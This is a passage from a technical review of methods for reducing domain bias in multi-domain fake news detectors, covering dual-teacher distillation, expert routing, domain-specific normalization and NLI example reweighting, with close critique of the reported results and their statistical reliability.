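Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) provide some support for this choice in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* They distilled models trained with eight debiasing methods, and with none, on two text and two image datasets. They measured bias as the gap between performance on ordinary test items and on items where a misleading shortcut fails. Debiasing transferred best when teacher and student were similar in size. In one comparison with a very small student and no debiasing method, a larger teacher increased the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.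 However, these students copied predictions, so the results may not apply to students that copy distances.

### Copying the accurate teacher's predictions

The student copies the accurate teacher's estimate of how likely each post is to be fake, which gives it more information than the labels do. The teacher, M3FEND, compares a post with its memory of every domain, so it can treat a story about a drug company's shares as related to both Health and Finance. Its predictions reflect that comparison, so the student can learn from it without having such a memory itself.

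The loss has the same form as the distance loss:

prediction loss = τ² × KL(teacher's softened predictions, student's softened predictions).

As before, softening means dividing by the temperature τ before applying the softmax. Here, the values divided are the scores that a network turns into probabilities. At τ = 4, one post's 95% probability of being fake becomes 68%, and another's 60% becomes 53%. The student can still learn the difference in the teacher's confidence between the two posts.

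The teacher's probabilities also contain its domain bias, which the student can learn along with the useful information. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) demonstrates this risk with a network that classifies gender from photographs of faces. Trained without a teacher, the student was about equally accurate across races. The teacher was more accurate on average, but less accurate for one race than for the others. Imitating it raised the student's accuracy overall, but less for that race, so the student's accuracy became uneven.

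The temperature can also affect fairness. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) found that higher temperatures reduced students' gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds on three datasets with demographic groups, sometimes making them fairer than their teachers. On standard image datasets, however, higher temperatures preserved the teacher's uneven accuracy across classes, while lower ones left the student closer to a model trained without a teacher. Li and colleagues do not report their temperature, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose one, which could change the amount of bias.

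### Shifting weight between the teachers

The student's full loss combines the three parts:

student's loss = w_debiased × distance loss + w_accurate × prediction loss + w_label × label loss.

The weights matter because the teachers can give the student conflicting training signals. The survey *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (2022) notes that a debiasing loss may conflict with distillation and make the student generalize worse. *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (2021) notes that adding a fairness term to a distillation term can create another trade-off that needs tuning. That paper's method uses a single term for both purposes. The student is meant to learn, from a teacher that may be biased, only the features that help predict the label without distinguishing the groups.

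Another way to reduce the conflict is to choose two teachers that both promote fairness. *Toward Fair Graph Neural Networks Via Dual-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2024) does this for models that classify linked items, such as the members of a social network. One teacher is trained only on the items' features and the other only on the links. Training on partial data may make each teacher less accurate, but the student also learns from the complete data.

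Li and colleagues keep their opposing teachers and adjust the weights during training. They calculate how F1 and bias changed and update the weights by a momentum rule, which combines the old weight with the latest changes:

new w_debiased = m × old w_debiased − (1 − m) × (ΔBias − ΔF1)

new w_accurate = 1 − new w_debiased.

The coefficient m is at least 0 and less than 1, and a higher value makes the weights respond less to the latest changes. Li and colleagues do not give its value or the starting weights. They also have no corresponding rule for w_label.

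Suppose m is 0.9 and each teacher has a weight of 0.5. Over one epoch, Total disparity rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and F1 rises from 0.900 to 0.910. If "change" means the new value minus the old one, the update is

new w_debiased = 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.441.

If bias and F1 had not changed, the weight would have been 0.450. The rise in bias thus lowered the debiased teacher's weight, although one would expect it to increase the weight. Li and colleagues call ΔBias and ΔF1 changes but do not define their signs. If both instead measured improvement, ΔBias would be −0.10, ΔF1 would be +0.01, and the new weight would be 0.461, which is a more sensible response to the rise in bias.

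Even so, the debiased teacher's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.461, because the rule multiplies the old weight by m in every epoch. It would stay at 0.5 only if ΔF1 − ΔBias equalled 0.5 in every epoch, whatever the value of m, and changes that large cannot continue for long. Under the rule as printed, the weight therefore shrinks towards zero once performance settles, and the accurate teacher ends up with nearly all the influence, whichever way the changes are defined. With m = 0.9 and no further changes, the weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.17 in ten epochs.

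Li and colleagues also do not say which data they used to measure the changes. If they used the test set, it influenced training, and the reported results would be too favourable. A separate validation set would avoid this problem, but its small domains would make the measured bias noisy.

### Results on Weibo21 and the English data

The table compares TextCNN-S students trained with each accurate teacher against four other detectors. StyleLSTM is a recurrent network that uses writing-style features and has no debiasing component.

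| Detector | Weibo21: F1 | Weibo21: Total disparity | English: F1 | English: Total disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDFEND | 0.912 | 1.105 | 0.843 | 0.545 |
| M3FEND | 0.921 | 1.097 | 0.845 | 0.587 |
| EANN | 0.902 | 0.785 | 0.802 | 0.267 |
| StyleLSTM | 0.905 | 1.108 | 0.827 | 0.280 |
| Student taught by MDFEND | 0.921 | 0.750 | 0.829 | 0.261 |
| Student taught by M3FEND | 0.929 | 0.748 | 0.836 | 0.270 |

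On Weibo21, the student taught by M3FEND had a 32% lower Total disparity than M3FEND and an F1 0.008 higher, which corresponds to about 15 test posts. If the result is repeatable, M3FEND was not on the Pareto frontier, since a smaller network improved on both measures. Part of M3FEND's disparity could then be removed without losing accuracy.

F1 rose most in small domains, from 0.820 to 0.926 in Science and from 0.879 to 0.929 in Education. The lowest F1 in any domain rose from 0.820 to 0.896, and only Entertainment's F1 fell, from 0.932 to 0.929, so this does not look like levelling down. However, the Science and Education gains each amount to only about five test posts.

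Differences between domains shrank more for missed fakes than for false alarms. FNED fell by 41%, from 0.587 to 0.345, while FPED fell by 21%, from 0.510 to 0.404. Li and colleagues do not report the student's error rates for each domain, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, it wrongly flags fewer true disaster warnings than M3FEND does.

On the English data, the student's Total disparity was 54% lower than M3FEND's, but its F1 was also lower, at 0.836 compared with 0.845. F1 fell in all three domains, from 0.824 to 0.807 for celebrity news, from 0.848 to 0.829 for politics and from 0.939 to 0.933 for COVID-19. Li and colleagues suggest that the domains are too different for the student to learn much that applies to all of them.

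On the English data, StyleLSTM without any debiasing had almost the same Total disparity as the student and an F1 only 0.009 lower. An ordinary convolutional text network also had a Total disparity of 0.279, with an F1 of 0.811. The student's lower disparity compared with M3FEND may therefore come largely from its simpler architecture. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the teachers, Li and colleagues would need to report results for the same student trained on the English data without teachers.

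### What each part contributes

For Weibo21, the paper does report this comparison, along with versions that leave out one teacher or the momentum rule. M3FEND is the accurate teacher throughout.

| Training | TextCNN-S: F1 | TextCNN-S: Total disparity | BiGRU-S: F1 | BiGRU-S: Total disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.914 | 1.122 | 0.900 | 1.108 |
| Adversarial, with entropy term | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.874 | 0.796 |
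| Debiased teacher only | 0.911 | 0.779 | 0.898 | 0.869 |
| Accurate teacher only | 0.919 | 1.099 | 0.913 | 0.969 |
| Both teachers, no momentum rule | 0.921 | 0.951 | 0.913 | 0.861 |
| Both teachers, momentum rule | 0.929 | 0.748 | 0.914 | 0.763 |

Copying the debiased teacher's distances lowered F1 much less than adversarial training did, and in both networks the student kept about 77% of the teacher's reduction in Total disparity. TextCNN-S lost 0.003 in F1 instead of 0.017, and BiGRU-S lost 0.002 instead of 0.026. A likely reason is that the student has no adversary of its own, so it can keep using words that reveal the domain when they also help identify fakes.

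The incomplete transfer agrees with Cheng and colleagues' general finding that debiasing weakens in the student. They also compared students trained with the same debiasing methods, with and without a teacher. The teacher improved performance on ordinary items but changed it by at most about one point on items where the shortcut fails. Li and colleagues' student gained more evenness from its teacher, perhaps because it used no other debiasing method.

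The accurate teacher raised F1 by 0.005 in TextCNN-S and 0.013 in BiGRU-S. TextCNN-S ended with almost the same Total disparity as M3FEND, as one would expect if it had copied M3FEND's domain bias, but BiGRU-S had less disparity than both M3FEND and its own earlier version. Li and colleagues suggest that distillation itself limits how much redundant information a student learns.

Using both teachers without the momentum rule gave TextCNN-S a higher F1 than using the debiased teacher alone, but halved the improvement in Total disparity. Li and colleagues explain that neither the student nor M3FEND has an adversary, so the student learns mostly from M3FEND. For BiGRU-S, by contrast, F1 rose by 0.015 and Total disparity hardly changed.

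Adding the momentum rule reduced Total disparity by 0.20 in TextCNN-S and 0.10 in BiGRU-S, and raised F1 by 0.008 and 0.001 respectively. This benefit is hard to explain, because the printed formula tends to shift weight towards M3FEND, which should worsen the problem that Li and colleagues describe. The code may differ from the formula, or the starting weight may have favoured the debiased teacher. Li and colleagues also do not state the fixed weights in the version without the rule, so the improvement could come from better average weights rather than from adjusting them during training. Testing a range of fixed weights would show whether adjusting the weights during training helps.

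The complete method gives a better compromise but does not remove the trade-off for TextCNN-S. The adversarially trained version had the lowest Total disparity, 0.676, with an F1 of 0.897. The dual-teacher student's F1 was 0.032 higher, equivalent to about 59 more correctly classified posts, but its Total disparity was also 0.073 higher. For BiGRU-S, the dual-teacher student was better than the adversarially trained version on both measures, although its F1 of 0.914 was below M3FEND's 0.921.

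### How much could be chance

Li and colleagues report no repeated runs here either. Feng and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with theirs, later averaged every result over five runs with different random seeds. Feng and colleagues describe the dual-teacher framework as limited to text and leave it out of the detectors they compare, so their experiments do not test Li and colleagues' results.

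Sampling noise in Total disparity is a rough guide to which differences matter. On a fifth of Weibo21, the score of the hypothetical, perfectly even detector described earlier would have a standard deviation of about 0.09. A less even detector's score would vary somewhat more. Detectors tested on the same posts share some of this noise, but changing the random seed used in training adds further variation.

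By this standard, the fall from M3FEND's 1.097 to the student's 0.748 is probably real, as is most of the reduction from copying the debiased teacher's distances. The entropy term's effects on Total disparity (0.077 and 0.017) and the 0.073 difference between the adversarially trained TextCNN-S and the dual-teacher version are too small to be convincing from single runs. The momentum rule's effect is clearer for TextCNN-S than for BiGRU-S. The F1 advantage over M3FEND, which amounts to 15 posts, could also disappear with another random seed.

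Li and colleagues also do not test keeping M3FEND and moving its cut-off separately in each domain, which would take little extra work. Their results therefore do not show whether training a debiased teacher and a student gives a better compromise than adjusting the detector they started with.

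## Giving domains their own experts and normalization

Methods such as domain-adversarial training are meant to remove domain information from a detector's features. Other researchers keep that information but confine it to certain parts of the network, because the same clue can suggest different labels in different domains. For example, Ke, Kachuee and Lee (2022) report in *Domain-Aware Contrastive Knowledge Transfer for Multi-domain Imbalanced Data* that the word "Trump" appeared often both in fake news about COVID-19 and in real news about government.

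### The seesaw problem

A shared network can improve in one domain at the expense of another. *Progressive Layered Extraction (PLE)* (2020) called this the seesaw phenomenon in recommender systems, where one network learns several prediction tasks at once. *Improving Fake News Detection of Influential Domain via Domain- and Instance-Level Transfer* (Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied the term to fake news detection, using the example of EANN, which had an F1 of 0.927 in Military but 0.871 in Politics.

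That gap alone does not show that the gain in Military caused a loss in Politics. The original Weibo21 experiments by Nan and colleagues are better evidence because they compare the same convolutional text network trained on each domain separately and on all nine together. The table gives the network's and MDFEND's F1 scores, averaged over ten runs.

| Domain | Trained on this domain only | Trained on all domains | MDFEND |
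|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.830 |
| Military | 0.778 | 0.884 | 0.939 |
| Education | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| Disaster | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| Politics | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.887 |
| Health | 0.905 | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| Finance | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.895 |
| Entertainment | 0.859 | 0.846 | 0.907 |
| Society | 0.873 | 0.854 | 0.898 |

Pooling the domains raised the simple network's F1 in Military and Finance and lowered it in the other seven. The average over domains rose only slightly, from 0.838 to 0.840. Science has the fewest posts, yet its F1 fell, so pooling does not reliably help small domains.

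*OneRank* (2026), which describes a recommender system, attributes the seesaw to conflicting gradients on shared weights. In the "Trump" example, training on fake stories about COVID-19 raises the word's shared weight, and training on real stories about government lowers it. The weight ends up in between and fits neither domain well.

Nan, Wang and colleagues respond by favouring one domain. Their method, DITFEND, first trains a general detector on all domains. It then trains a language model on the chosen domain and gives more weight to items from other domains that the model predicts well. Finally, it adapts the general detector to the chosen domain using the weighted items. With a detector built on the language model RoBERTa, this raised F1 in Politics from 0.837 to 0.878, but in Health only from 0.909 to 0.912. They report results only for the chosen domain, so the effect on the others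 is unknown.

### Between one shared model and many separate ones

Ke and colleagues compared several ways of dividing a network between domains. They called the problem multi-domain imbalanced learning, in which both the classes and the domains are imbalanced, and some domains resemble each other while others conflict. They tested these methods on product reviews, single sentences from reviews, and a mixture of rumours and fake news. In another test, they reversed the labels of the review sentences in 9 of 19 domains, so that "positive" there meant "negative".

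The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over domains so that each counts equally.

| Data | One shared model | Separate final layers | MDFEND | Ke and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 80.6 | 74.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Review sentences | 82.5 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Rumours and fake news | 68.8 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 74.2 |
| Review sentences, some labels reversed | 51.9 | 76.3 | 73.8 | 77.8 |

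On ordinary data, separate final layers did worse than a shared model because each layer was trained on only the few items from its own domain. With reversed labels, the shared model did little better than guessing. MDFEND, which shares some of its network and adapts the rest, came close to the better of the two in every test.

Ke and colleagues did better still by learning a mask for each domain that scales every feature by a number between 0 and 1. The masks can keep the same features for related domains and suppress the features of one domain in another that conflicts with it. The training sets were very small, though, and some of the other methods did not converge reliably. Also, AUROC measures only how well a model ranks items, so it cannot show whether one cut-off produces different error rates in different domains.

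### Routing posts to experts

MDFEND uses a mixture of experts, which is a set of small networks whose outputs are combined in different proportions for each post. A domain gate chooses the proportions:

1. BERT turns the post's words into vectors.
2. Each expert i extracts its own features, r_i, from these vectors.
3. The gate reads a learned vector for the post's domain and a summary of its text, and gives each expert a weight a_i. The weights add up to 1.
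4. The classifier receives the weighted sum of the features, v = Σ a_i r_i.

If the gate gives three experts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a Finance post, a softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. These weights also scale the gradients that each expert receives through the weighted sum, so the post influences the first expert about seven times as strongly as the third. Domains that use different experts therefore interfere less with each other during training.

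MDFEND had a higher F1 than the separately trained networks in all nine domains of Weibo21, so it avoided the seesaw on this measure. Some of the gain comes from its word vectors rather than the gate, because MDFEND uses BERT's and the separately trained networks used older ones.

In Li and colleagues' tests on Weibo21, MDFEND had a higher F1 than StyleLSTM, which has no debiasing component. Its errors were about as uneven, though, with almost the same Total disparity. A likely reason is that MDFEND's gate passes domain information to the classifier, which can then learn each domain's label rates.

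### DAMMFND and a domain-gated rumour detector

Lu, Tong and Ye (2025), in *DAMMFND*, try to separate domain information from the rest of a post's content. Their detector uses three views of each post: its text, its image, and the two combined. In each view, one mask selects features that should predict the domain, and another selects features that should not. Gates then control how much of the domain information returns to the classifier, and a final layer uses that information to weight the predictions from the three views.

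To keep domain information out of the second set of features, DAMMFND trains a domain classifier to assign every domain the same probability when given those features. Adversarial training instead trains the domain classifier to identify the domain as accurately as possible. A classifier trained only to give equal probabilities could ignore the features, leaving the domain information in them. DAMMFND may prevent this by using the same classifier for both sets of features, but its formulas don't show whether it does.

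Lu and colleagues report that the separation raised accuracy on Weibo21 from 93.1% to 94.7%. Gains in some domains still came with a loss in another, since their model's F1 was higher than MMDFND's in Education (0.932 vs. 0.852) and Finance (0.941 vs. 0.884) but lower in Society, the largest domain (0.917 vs. 0.945).

In *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks* (2026), Sheikhqoraei, Heshmati and colleagues use a gate like MDFEND's to separate rumours from other posts. They collected 8,037 Persian posts from X in seven domains. The detector's seven experts also use information about the post's author, such as follower count. Over ten runs, the detector averaged 79.98% accuracy, compared with 78.18% for MDFEND.

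The detector's accuracy was highest in Military, at 90.10%. But 153 of the 167 Military posts are rumours, so labelling every one a rumour would be about 92% accurate. The detector's F1 there was 61.57%, its lowest in any domain. Sheikhqoraei and colleagues attribute the low F1 to the shortage of non-rumour posts and suggest collecting or generating more.

Neither paper measures how much error rates differ between domains. Feng and colleagues do measure this for Expert-Guided Mutual Distillation (EGMD, July 2026).

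### How EGMD works

EGMD trains a teacher and a student at the same time. The teacher has domain-specific normalization and a mixture of experts, and the student has a separate branch for each domain. After training, EGMD drops the teacher and classifies each post with a single student branch.

Before passing a post to either network, EGMD compares the post's text with its image. It multiplies the features of both by the same number between 1 and 2, which depends on how well the text and image match. The number is only a hint about whether the news is real, since real news often uses stock photographs.

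**Normalization.** The teacher then normalizes the combined features z:

normalized z = γ_d × (z − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε) + β_d.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the whole training batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Only the learned scale γ_d and shift β_d differ between domains.

*Domain-Specific Batch Normalization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes an earlier method that also computes a separate mean and variance for each domain. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) treats these as independent choices, so EGMD's version is one of several possible designs.

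The choice matters when label rates differ between domains. Suppose a feature averages +1 in fake posts and −1 in real ones, in every domain. Its mean across all posts is 0.52 in Disaster and −0.45 in Finance. Subtracting each domain's own mean would move the average for fake posts to 0.48 in Disaster and 1.45 in Finance. With one cut-off for both domains, the detector would miss more fakes in Disaster and raise more false alarms in Finance, much as it would under demographic parity.

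EGMD avoids this problem by subtracting the same mean from every post, but this leaves the differences between domains in place. The learned shift β_d can reduce or increase these differences. It can even work like a separate cut-off for each domain, which would let the teacher use the label rates again.

A gate takes the normalized features and a learned domain vector as input and weights the experts, as in MDFEND. Feng and colleagues expect some experts to learn patterns specific to one domain and others to learn signs of fake news that hold in every domain. The training loss has no term that directly rewards this specialization.

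**Domain prototypes.** For each domain, EGMD keeps a running average of its posts' features, called a prototype:

new prototype = 0.9 × old prototype + 0.1 × mean features of the domain's posts in the batch.

A batch of 64 posts contains fewer than two from Science on average, and almost one batch in five has none, so the Science prototype is computed from very few posts at a time. Feng and colleagues describe the prototypes as anchors that keep the student's branches from drifting apart, but the printed loss has no term that pulls features towards them. In testing, if a post's domain is unknown, EGMD chooses the branch with the most similar prototype.

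**Agreement between branches.** Another part of the loss penalizes the student's branches for disagreeing about whether a post is fake:

agreement loss = Σ KL(prediction of branch j, prediction of branch k),

summed over all pairs of different branches, in both directions. An ambiguous post might have a 76% chance of being fake according to the Disaster branch and 27% according to the Finance branch, simply because the branches have learned their domains' label rates. These two predictions add about 1.05 to the loss, and equal predictions would add nothing. This term therefore acts directly on one cause of domain bias. By the earlier reasoning, it should also cost some accuracy when the test data have the same label rates.

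If the branches agreed completely, there would be no point in separating them, so the weight of this term matters. Feng and colleagues set the weight to 0.3. Raising it to 0.5 increased Total disparity from 0.49 to 0.57 without improving accuracy.

**Distillation.** Finally, the student learns from the teacher in two ways. One loss makes the student's features for a post more similar to the teacher's features for that post than to those of other posts. The other makes it copy the teacher's softened probabilities, as in the dual-teacher framework. The full loss is

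loss = label loss + 0.3 × agreement loss + 0.3 × (feature loss + probability loss).

### Results on Weibo21 and FineFake

Feng and colleagues also tested EGMD on 5,259 items from six domains in FineFake, an English dataset. Label rates ranged from 44% in Society to 74% in Business. MiMOE-FND, another detector in the comparison, uses experts to model how text and images interact.

| Detector | Weibo21: accuracy | Weibo21: worst domain | Weibo21: Total disparity | FineFake: accuracy | FineFake: worst domain | FineFake: Total disparity |
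|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGMD | 91.63% | 89.66% | 0.542 | 87.33% | 84.07% | 0.360 |
| DAMMFND | 91.58% | 86.96% | 0.930 | 85.79% | 76.36% | 0.645 |
| MMDFND | 88.65% | 75.00% | 1.586 | 84.27% | 76.36% | 1.014 |
| MiMOE-FND | 86.70% | 83.03% | 0.906 | 79.94% | 75.65% | 1.168 |

EGMD had the highest accuracy, the best worst-domain accuracy and the lowest Total disparity on both datasets. Low disparity alone does not show that a detector is good. MRML, a detector from 2023, had a Total disparity of 0.563 on Weibo21, close to EGMD's, but its accuracy was only 71.72%.

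On Weibo21, EGMD and DAMMFND have almost the same average accuracy but do well in different domains. EGMD is more accurate in six, with the largest gain in Military (94.74%, compared with 86.96% for DAMMFND). It is about four points less accurate in each of Politics, Disaster and Entertainment, and Disaster is its weakest domain at 89.66%. On FineFake, EGMD's largest gain is in Conflict (89.09%, compared with 76.36%), but it is less accurate than DAMMFND in Health and Entertainment.

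The Weibo21 results assume that EGMD is given each post's true domain. When it selected a branch by prototype instead, accuracy fell to 90.63%, below DAMMFND's, and Total disparity rose to 0.614. Even with a randomly chosen branch, accuracy was 89.27% and Total disparity was 0.723. The small drop in accuracy suggests that the branches mostly agree, as the agreement term is meant to ensure.

### What the normalization contributes

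Feng and colleagues removed parts of EGMD one at a time. Without the domain-specific normalization, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points on both Weibo21 and Weibo, an older dataset from the same platform. But total disparity rose from 0.551 to 0.943 on Weibo and from about 0.54 to 0.65 on Weibo21. They conclude that normalization mainly changes how errors are spread across domains. Removing the prototypes reduced accuracy the most, by 3.0 points on Weibo and 3.8 on Weibo21.

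They also tested EGMD on Weibo21 by adding its parts one at a time. With only the comparison of text and image, Total disparity was 0.933. Adding normalization lowered it to 0.773, adding the experts lowered it to 0.698, and adding agreement between branches lowered it to 0.594. The complete model reached 0.542. Normalization lowered disparity the most, but it was added first, when there was the most disparity to remove.

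The larger effect, on Weibo, may depend on a few posts, because the dataset has only 45 real posts in its International domain. If a fifth of them were used for testing, one false alarm among those nine posts would change the domain's FPR by 11 percentage points.

### How far to trust the comparison

The accuracies in small domains suggest that the Weibo21 test set was also very small. In Science, EGMD's 96.43% equals 27 correct posts out of 28, and MMDFND's 75.00% equals 21 out of 28. In Military, their scores of 94.74% and 97.37% equal 36 and 37 out of 38. These counts are inferred from the percentages, but the two detectors' scores in the other domains also fit whole numbers of posts. Together, the scores suggest that the test set was about a tenth of Weibo21.

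If so, one post changes the score by 3.6 points in Science and 2.6 points in Military. EGMD leads MMDFND by six posts in Science, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 82% to 100% and 55% to 89%).

Feng and colleagues state that they averaged all results over five runs. An average over five runs on 28 posts could fall between whole numbers of posts, as 95.7% does, so it would be surprising if every domain score for two detectors happened to match a whole number of posts. The domain scores may come from a single run, with only the overall figures averaged.

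On a test set of this size, the perfectly even detector described earlier would have a Total disparity of about 0.6 to 0.7 from sampling noise alone. EGMD's 0.542 is no higher than chance would produce. MMDFND's 1.586 is far higher, so its errors almost certainly differ between domains. The evidence is weaker for DAMMFND, at 0.930.

DAMMFND's scores also do not fit the same test set. Its 94.12% in Science equals 16 out of 17, and its 86.96% in Military equals 20 out of 23. Neither percentage is possible with 28 or 38 posts. Feng and colleagues say that all detectors used identical settings, but these figures suggest that DAMMFND was tested on different posts, which could explain part of the difference between its scores and EGMD's.

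The older detectors also did much worse in this comparison than in earlier work. Lu and colleagues measured 94.7% accuracy on Weibo21 for DAMMFND and 93.9% for MMDFND, both higher than EGMD's 91.63%. They report an F1 of 0.937 for MMDFND in the Science domain, where Feng and colleagues found an accuracy of 75.00%. Different data splits or training settings could explain these discrepancies, which are larger than the accuracy differences between the methods.

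A test across datasets gives some further support for EGMD's evenness. Feng and colleagues trained detectors on Weibo and tested them on Weibo21, which has different label rates. In Military, for example, 43% of the posts are fake in Weibo and 65% in Weibo21, so a detector that relies on the old rate will make mistakes. EGMD's accuracy fell to 79.44%, but it still had the lowest Total disparity, at 0.463. DAMMFND had the next lowest, at 0.628, with an accuracy of 76.74%.

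## Reweighting biased examples and lowering confidence on them

A developer can also keep the network as it is and change how much each training example counts. Most of these methods come from research on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

Models trained on MNLI, a dataset with 392,702 training pairs, learn that a hypothesis probably follows from its premise if the premise contains all its words. But "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Word overlap is comparable to the domain in fake news detection, because both predict the label in the training data but don't determine it.

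Debiasing lowers accuracy on ordinary test data, where the cue still predicts the label, but raises it on challenge data built so that the cue fails. In HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, every hypothesis repeats words from its premise, but only about half of the hypotheses follow from their premises.

### Learning what the cue cannot explain

Several methods start with a deliberately weak "biased model" that sees only the cue, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Let b be the probability that this model gives to the correct label, and p the probability that the main model gives to it. Example reweighting trains the main model with

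loss = −(1 − b)^γ × log p.

This version appears in Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. The exponent γ sets the strength of the reweighting. With γ = 1, a pair keeps 10% of its weight if b is 90%, and 95% if b is 5%.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, multiply the two models' predictions instead:

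combined probability of label k = b_k × p_k ÷ Σ b_j × p_j

loss = −log(combined probability of the correct label).

The biased model stays fixed during this training, and only the main model makes predictions afterwards. Other researchers call the method a product of experts.

Suppose the main model initially gives each of the three labels a probability of one third. For the correct label, the training signal is 1 minus the combined probability. If b is 90%, the signal is 0.10, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. If the cue points to the wrong label and b is 5%, the signal is 0.95. If b is 100%, the main model learns nothing from the pair. If the biased model gives all labels equal probability, training proceeds as usual.

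To address domain bias, the biased model could be given only the domain, so that it would learn each domain's label rates. The main model would then have to learn only the evidence in the text. In the earlier example comparing one threshold with two, this gives the single threshold, which has equal error rates but lower accuracy. Adding the biased model back at test time would recover the accuracy but also bring back the unequal error rates.

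Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, saw the same effect in natural language inference. When they added the biased model back to a main model trained by residual fitting, accuracy on MNLI returned to its original level, but performance on HANS became poor again.

### Why ordinary accuracy falls

He and colleagues give two reasons for the loss. Residual fitting does not optimize accuracy on data distributed like the training set, and the model learns less from examples that fit the cue, which shrinks the effective training set. Most examples in MNLI fit the cue. A biased model using hand-built features, mainly word overlap, was right for 65.4% of the development pairs, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

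They also tried discarding every training pair that the biased model got right. The table shows results for BERT with the hand-built features. The HANS columns cover the pairs that share words in any order.

| Training | MNLI accuracy | HANS: F1 for entailment | HANS: F1 for non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 67.2 | 7.8 |
| Residual fitting | 81.7% | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Discarding | 51.7% | 10.0 | 66.0 |

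Residual fitting lowered the MNLI score by 2.8 points and improved both classes on HANS. Discarding examples instead left the model with mostly pairs for which the cue was wrong, and it apparently learned the cue in reverse. It rarely predicted entailment on HANS, so its high score for non-entailment does not show better understanding.

Weaker networks lost more accuracy from residual fitting. One that ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 58.8% on MNLI. He et al. attribute such losses partly to limited capacity, since this kind of network can learn little beyond what the biased model has already learned.

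They also created an artificial cue in SNLI, another inference dataset, by adding a label word to the start of each hypothesis. In training, the word gave the correct label for a chosen share of the pairs and was random for the rest, while in testing it was always random. When the share was 90%, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy, while residual fitting never lost more than about 5. When the word was always correct in training, both methods did no better than guessing. Reweighting needs some examples that contradict the cue, so a domain that contained only fake posts would present the same problem.

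### Softening the teacher's predictions

Confidence regularization, the method of Utama and colleagues, keeps the cue-fitting examples but makes their training targets less certain:

1. Train a teacher on the ordinary labels.
2. Train a biased model on the cue and record b, the probability it gives to each example's correct label.
3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − b and rescale them so that they add up to 1.
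4. Train a new model with the teacher's architecture to reproduce the rescaled probabilities.

Suppose the teacher gives three labels probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. If b is 0.8, the exponent is 0.2 and the targets become 47%, 26% and 26%. If b is 0.2, they become 83%, 8% and 8%. The targets stay unchanged at b = 0 and become equal at b = 1. A b of 0.8 corresponds to a distillation temperature of 5, and because b varies by example, so does the temperature. For any b below 1, the teacher's most likely label keeps the highest probability, so the student can still learn from the example.

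They tested the method on three tasks, averaging most results over five runs. Besides MNLI, they used FEVER, where a model judges whether evidence supports a claim but can often guess the answer from the claim's wording alone. In the third task, QQP, a model judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Its challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs of questions that share most of their words.

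| Ordinary data / challenge data | Ordinary: BERT / residual fitting / confidence regularization | Challenge: BERT / residual fitting / confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI / HANS | 84.6% / 83.0% / 84.7% | 61.1% / 69.2% / 69.1% |
| FEVER / Symmetric, version 1 | 85.8% / 83.3% / 86.4% | 57.9% / 61.7% / 60.5% |
| QQP / PAWS, same meaning | 88.4% / 80.8% / 85.0% | 96.9% / 71.0% / 91.0% |
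| QQP / PAWS, different meaning | 92.5% / 93.5% / 91.5% | 9.8% / 49.9% / 19.8% |

On MNLI, confidence regularization preserved ordinary accuracy and matched residual fitting on HANS. Utama and colleagues describe the gain on HANS as 7 points, although their averages differ by 8. On FEVER, confidence regularization improved ordinary accuracy. An existing method that reweights examples by word pairs in the claim lost only 0.3 points of ordinary accuracy on FEVER but did slightly better on both versions of the challenge set.

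The method worked poorly on QQP. The biased model could solve almost 80% of the training examples, and for 53% of them b was above 0.8, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most targets were therefore close to uniform and gave the model little to learn from. Accuracy fell for both classes of ordinary questions, while accuracy on PAWS pairs with different meanings rose by only 10 points.

Part of the improvement on HANS comes from distillation itself, since copying the teacher without any softening raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%. Softening also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on MNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points.

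Preserving the teacher's preferred label could be a drawback when the bias comes from the domain. For example, a teacher might give each of 100 Disaster posts with uninformative text a 76% probability of being fake. If the biased model knows only the domain, b is 0.76 for the 76 fake posts and 0.24 for the 24 real ones. The softened targets average about 60% fake, so a model that reproduces this average still flags all 100 posts as fake. Residual fitting would bring the main model's estimate to 50%. Confidence regularization may therefore keep accuracy partly because it leaves more of the domain's label rate in the predictions than residual fitting does.

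### The cue inside a debiased model

None of these methods requires the network to remove the cue from its features. Mendelson and Belinkov tested how easily a probe could recover the cue from the features of debiased BERT models. Their measure, compression, is close to 1 if the features do not help the probe and rises as the cue becomes easier to extract.

Debiasing made word overlap easier to extract from models trained on MNLI, raising compression from 3.2 after ordinary training to between 3.6 and 4.9. Accuracy on the HANS pairs that break this cue also rose, from 38.9% to between 53.2% and 75.3%. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened example reweighting by raising γ from 1 to 4, the cue became even easier to extract.

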